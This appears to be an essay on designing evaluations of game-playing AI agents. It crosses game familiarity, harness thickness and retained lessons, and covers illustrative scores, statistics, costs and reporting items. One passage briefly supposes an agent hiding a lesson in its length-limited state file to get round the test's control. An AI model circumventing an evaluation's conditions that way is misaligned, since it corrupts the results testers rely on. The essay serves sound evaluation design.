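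The company might instead claim that its model plays well with little help. The tester then runs the model in a thin harness and compares it with other models in the same harness, or with itself in a thicker one. *Corral*, the test framework in *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (2026), tests research agents this way, varying the model and the scaffold independently on the same tasks. The model may use anything it remembers about the game, so the game can be well documented, but the result shouldn't be extended to other games. Every model should get the same information and tools. The formatting can differ because, as the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science points out, a prompt that suits a model badly reveals little about what it can do.

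The third claim is that the model can learn a game it doesn't know. To test this, the tester compares runs in which the agent can use what it has learned with runs in which it can't.

The choice of games also limits how general a claim the test can support. According to *AI Agents That Matter*, the right held-out samples depend on how general the agent is meant to be. One unseen Pokémon game may be enough for an agent that plays Pokémon, but a claim about games in general needs unseen games from other genres.

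### Two objections

One objection is that prior knowledge is part of skill. Well-read people are often better at their jobs, and we don't discount their performance because their reading helped.

This is right for the first two claims, and the tester shouldn't subtract anything. But someone who counts facts about one game as skill still needs to know how far the score falls when those facts stop applying, because that drop predicts how the agent will do on an undocumented task.

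The other objection is that developers will always deploy models in good harnesses, so testing them in a minimal one is artificial and may even be like testing a person with part of the brain switched off.

This is a good argument against testing only the thin harness. But developers built some of the best-known Pokémon tools after watching an agent get stuck. On a new task, the agent will have the general parts of its harness, such as memory and a way to run code, but it won't have the equivalent of a boulder-puzzle tool until somebody has seen it fail. The thick harness in a test should therefore contain only what a developer could have ready before seeing the game.

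### The eight conditions

The design has three factors with two settings each, which makes eight conditions, or cells:

- *Game.* One game has many published guides and the other has almost none. A recall quiz on both checks that the model knows the first and not the second.
- *Harness.* The thin harness provides screenshots, a button tool and notes. The thick one adds a map that fills in as the agent explores, a pathfinder and a critic. Neither contains facts about the games.
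- *Lessons.* The agent keeps two files, one for its current state (location, team, items, immediate goal) and one for everything else it has found out. In half of the runs, the harness empties the second file whenever it condenses the conversation.

The agent writes both files in every run, so it spends about the same effort on notes in both settings. It could hide a lesson in the state file, so that file needs a length limit and the tester has to read some of the logs.

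The developer should build both harnesses on a third game and then freeze them. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science calls tuning on the final test data "one of the most common and consequential mistakes" in this kind of work. Both harnesses also have to delete all leftover files between runs, as a checklist from the UIUC Kang Lab requires.

A player that presses random buttons is a useful addition to the test. In *AI Agent Benchmarks are Broken*, ddkang reports that τ-bench, a customer-service benchmark, marked an agent that did nothing as correct on 38 percent of its airline tasks. If a random player with the thick harness reaches three milestones, the model deserves no credit for them.

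### A worked example

These scores are invented. Each is the average number of milestones reached, out of 20:

| Game | Lessons | Thin harness | Thick harness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Documented | Removed | 6 | 12 |
| Documented | Kept | 9 | 15 |
| Unfamiliar | Removed | 1 | 4 |
| Unfamiliar | Kept | 3 | 8 |

An effect is the difference between two cells that differ in only one factor. On the unfamiliar game, keeping the lessons is worth 3 − 1 = 2 milestones with the thin harness and 8 − 4 = 4 with the thick one. Each factor has four such differences:

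| Change | The four differences | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Lessons kept, not removed | Documented game: 3 (thin), 3 (thick). Unfamiliar game: 2 (thin), 4 (thick) | 3 |
| Thick harness, not thin | Documented game: 6 (removed), 6 (kept). Unfamiliar game: 3 (removed), 5 (kept) | 5 |
| Documented game, not unfamiliar | Thin harness: 5 (removed), 6 (kept). Thick harness: 8 (removed), 7 (kept) | 6.5 |

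On the unfamiliar game, the interaction of lessons and harness (the difference between the two gains) is 4 − 2 = 2, so the lessons add two milestones more when the agent also has the thick harness. Perhaps a note on the shop's location helps more if the agent has a map. On the documented game, the interaction is 3 − 3 = 0.

The three claims depend on different parts of the table. The product reaches 15 milestones in the documented game. With little help, the model reaches 9 there and 3 in the unfamiliar game. The gain of 2 to 4 milestones from lessons in the unfamiliar game is the evidence that the model learns. The average gain of 3 across both games is weaker evidence, because half of it comes from the documented game, where the lessons may include facts the model remembered from training.

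There is no single correct way to divide the product's success into percentages for memory, harness and learning, because each one's share depends on the order in which they are added. The best cell is 14 milestones above the worst. Starting from the worst cell, a tester could add lessons (2 milestones), then the thick harness (5), then the documented game (7). In the reverse order, the documented game adds 5, the harness 6 and the lessons 3.

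The direction of an interaction can depend on whether the tester compares differences or ratios. Lessons raise the score from 4 milestones to 8 with the thick harness and from 1 to 3 with the thin one, so they add more milestones with the thick harness but multiply the score by more with the thin one. The tester should therefore choose between the two measures before seeing the results.

### Interactions in published tests

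Testers have already used factorial designs on agents that do office work and answer questions. *ClawsBench* (2026) crossed two additions to an agent's scaffold, called skills and meta. With Gemini 3.1 Pro in one harness, the effect of skills was 47 percentage points, the effect of meta was 54, and their interaction was −51. Either addition alone lifted the more capable models from near zero to about 55 to 60 percent, and adding the other then helped little. *ClawsBench* attributes this to a ceiling on what the models could do in these tasks. A game test can have the same problem if the best agents reach all 20 milestones, because a score of 20 leaves no room to measure a gain from notes.

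It is hard to predict by intuition how factors such as the model and the scaffold will interact. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (2026), which used a set of tasks for general assistants, predicted in advance that the scaffold would matter more for weaker models. The scaffold's effect did differ between models, but not in the predicted direction. Claude Opus, the most capable Anthropic model in the test, had one of the largest gaps between scaffolds, at 28 points.

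With small samples, it is also easy to see interactions that aren't there. *More Is Not Always Better* (2026) tested all 32 combinations of five scaffold components on a question-answering task. A formula that added up the five separate effects explained 87 percent of the variation in combinations left out of the fit. Adding terms for all ten pairs of components improved the fit to the existing data but lowered the figure for left-out combinations to 75 percent, because the extra terms partly fitted noise. With only eight cells, a tester should name the one or two interactions of interest beforehand and treat any others as tentative.

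### Making the two games comparable

If the unfamiliar game is harder, the tester will mistake its difficulty for the agent's missing knowledge. To avoid this, the tester can time people who know neither game, with each person playing only one. The tester can then use these times to space the milestones, for example one for every six minutes of a typical newcomer's play, so that 20 milestones cover two hours in either game. For comparison, the Pokémon Emerald route that Karten and colleagues use has 15 milestones in 82 minutes of average human play, or one about every five and a half minutes.

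Closely spaced milestones also prevent a floor effect. If the agent scores zero in every cell for the unfamiliar game, the tester learns nothing about notes or harnesses. Red and Brown, and Crystal and Prism, are convenient pairs because Ashok and colleagues have already written a quiz for all four games. But most of their milestones are whole gym badges, and their agent reached none in the two fan-made games. Using both pairs would make it less likely that one unusual maze skews the result.

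Games that take people the same amount of time may differ in difficulty for agents, which mainly affects the comparison between games. It has less influence on the measured effects of lessons and harness, because the tester measures those within one game.

### Runs that end too early

Most runs will hit a budget limit before the game ends. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) explain in *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* that whether this is a problem depends on the claim being made. If the claim is about a product with a fixed budget, the limit is part of the test, though the score may not carry over to other budgets. If the claim is about what the model can do, the score is wrong when the limit cuts the model off too soon.

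The unit used to limit a run can favor one harness. An agent with a pathfinder may cross a town in one turn instead of ten. Karten and colleagues report that in the PokéAgent competition, Deepest's agent finished in the fewest steps, 649 compared with the winner's 1,608, but came fifth by time. Testers should therefore record turns, button presses, tokens and dollars at every milestone, so that readers can recalculate the results for any smaller budget.

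An unfinished run still provides information. Suppose three runs reach the first badge after 900 turns, after 1,400 turns and not at all within 2,000. The average of the two successes, 1,150, is too low because it leaves out the slowest run. Counting the third run as 2,000 turns gives 1,433, which is only a lower limit on the true average. The median is 1,400 however long the third run would have taken. If fewer than half of the runs succeed, the tester can only report that the median is above 2,000.

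Testers need to set a rule in advance for runs that end for outside reasons, such as a server failure. Otherwise they might rerun only those with disappointing results.

### How many runs

Five runs in each cell make 40 in total. Suppose the scores within a cell have a standard deviation of σ = 3 milestones, which is also an invented figure. With *n* runs per cell, the standard errors are:

| Quantity | Formula | Standard error, *n* = 5 | Example with 95% interval |
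|---|---|---|---|
| Average effect of lessons, all eight cells | σ√(1/(2*n*)) | 0.9 | 3 (1.1 to 4.9) |
| Effect of lessons, unfamiliar game, thick harness | σ√(2/*n*) | 1.9 | 4 (0.1 to 7.9) |
| Interaction of lessons and harness, unfamiliar game | σ√(4/*n*) | 2.7 | 2 (−3.5 to 7.5) |

Forty runs are enough to show that lessons help on average, and barely enough to show that they help in one particular pair of cells. They are far too few to detect the interaction reliably. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting an interaction of 2, the tester would need about 71 runs in each of four cells.

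These formulas assume that the scores vary about equally in every cell, which is unlikely if some cells have scores near 0 or 20. The bootstrap avoids that assumption, but with five runs per cell its intervals tend to be too narrow. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, a report from the US standards institute NIST, warns that common analyses of benchmarks can rest on unstated assumptions and misjudge uncertainty.

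Companies sometimes change the model behind a name without notice, so a tester who finished all the thin-harness runs in May and all the thick-harness runs in June might be comparing two models. Mixing the runs from all eight cells in random order spreads the effect of any such change across the cells.

### What it would cost

Hu's two priced runs of Claude Fable 5 give a rough estimate. They cost $73.50 in FireRed and $113.44 in the Team Rocket hack, for 2,000 turns each:

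1. The average is ($73.50 + $113.44) / 2 = $93.47 per run.
2. Forty runs, half of them in each game, cost 40 × $93.47 = $3,739, or roughly $3,700.
3. At 6 hours 45 minutes and 8 hours 43 minutes per run, they take about 309 hours, or 13 days if the tester runs them one after another.

Both runs used a thin harness and kept the notes, so there are no published costs for the other six cells. Those costs could differ because a critic adds model calls, a pathfinder may save some, and an agent without its notes may think longer. The estimate leaves out the cost of building the harnesses and paying people to play.

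At this price, the test covers only the opening of each game. Full playthroughs would cost at least $1,000 each by Hu's extrapolation, or at least $40,000 for the whole design.

A tester interested in only one claim can spend less. Testing whether the model learns takes only two cells, both using the unfamiliar game and the same harness, one with lessons kept and the other with lessons removed. If the true effect is 4 milestones, about ten runs per cell, costing about $2,300 in total, would usually be enough to detect it. Measuring the interaction properly would take 284 runs and cost about $32,000.

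### What the design can't identify

The tester can randomly assign runs to a harness and a notes setting, but can't randomly assign what the model saw in pretraining. The documented game differs from the undocumented one in its maps, graphics and difficulty as well as its guides, so any of these could explain a difference in scores. Matching the games and adding a second pair reduce this problem but don't remove it. Only someone who trains models could make two copies of a model, one with the guides in its training data and one without.

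A company may also have trained its model on the game itself. Hu raises this possibility for Claude, since Anthropic's public Pokémon stream gives it a motive, and suggests an easy check, which is to ask models from several companies, including some small ones, very detailed questions about FireRed. Special training would be a plausible explanation if Claude alone could name the creature that the boy in shorts on Route 3 uses first, but if all the large models could, public text and model size would probably be enough to explain it.

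The quiz is worth running, but it would miss the most important kind of training, which is practice through play. A model that had practiced this way might navigate much better without being able to state any more facts. Several companies' models have also played Pokémon in public, so equal scores could mean that all the companies had trained on Pokémon.

The eight cells wouldn't reveal such practice either. A ROM hack shares its menus, battles and controls with the official game, so practice on one probably helps with the other. That would raise the scores in all eight cells and might leave the differences between them almost unchanged. Hu concludes from the Team Rocket run that any special training didn't transfer to the hack, but one run can't show that without a comparable model that never had the training. A third game from another series would help somewhat, though a low score there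 could also mean that the model knows less about the genre. An outside tester has to depend on the company to disclose what it trained on.

### What to report

Reporting standards for agents are recent and scattered. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science leaves tests of agents to other documents, including a January 2026 draft that NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* announced for public comment. *Evaluation Cards* (2026) lists general questions about how evaluators planned, ran and recorded a test.

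Published papers often fall short of these standards. Moghadasi and Ghaderi (2026), in *What Twelve LLM Agent Benchmark Papers Disclose About Themselves*, scored papers from 0 to 1 on how fully they described the benchmark, harness, model settings, costs and failures. Eight papers on agent benchmarks averaged 0.38, compared with 0.66 for four older benchmarks without agents. None of the eight disclosed what it cost to run the models. One person did all the scoring in a single pass, and some judgments were debatable, such as a zero for the harness in a paper that didn't use one. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026) found a similar weakness in 24 systems that carry out research. The points where people stepped in were disclosed for 88 percent of the systems, but random seeds or records of runs were released for only 38 percent.

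For an agent that plays a long game, eight items cover most of what a reader needs to tell the three sources apart:

| Item | What to publish | Closest published requirement |
|---|---|---|
| Full prompt | Every instruction to every model in the harness, including sample notes | Moghadasi and Ghaderi: system prompt, in full or as a digital fingerprint |
| Tools | Each tool, its version and any rules of the game built into it | UIUC Kang Lab: versions of all tools |
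| State access | Every value the harness reads from the game's memory | Karten and colleagues: state representation |
| Interventions | What a person did during the run, when and why | Kapoor and colleagues: the same |
| Harness changes | Each change, with its date and the failure that prompted it | International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science: what changed, why, and the effect on results |
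| All attempts | Every run, including crashed, abandoned and practice runs | *Evaluation Cards*: failures and retries |
| Quiz score | The model's score on each game, without playing | International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science: consider contamination, but no quiz |
| Logs | All screenshots, model text, notes and button presses | Kirgis and colleagues: inputs, execution and outputs |

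Some of the general requirements are too weak for games. A fingerprint of the prompt proves that nobody changed it, but a reader can't search a fingerprint for hints. Kapoor and colleagues also ask for the cost, which any report on a run that stopped at a budget limit should include.

Their own test shows how to report interventions. They had an agent publish an iPhone app, with five human interventions along the way. They list the reasons for these, attributing four to Apple's rules or a software crash and one to the agent, which had lost track of its login details. They also admit that classifying the crash was a judgment call. With the same information about a Pokémon run, readers could decide for themselves whether telling the agent to talk to a Rocket Grunt twice was a bug fix or a hint.

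Logs take the most work to publish, but they can expose mistakes in the other seven items. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025), which compares agents across many benchmarks, used a program to search its logs and found that one ready-made harness had leaked test data to the model. It dropped that harness from its analysis.
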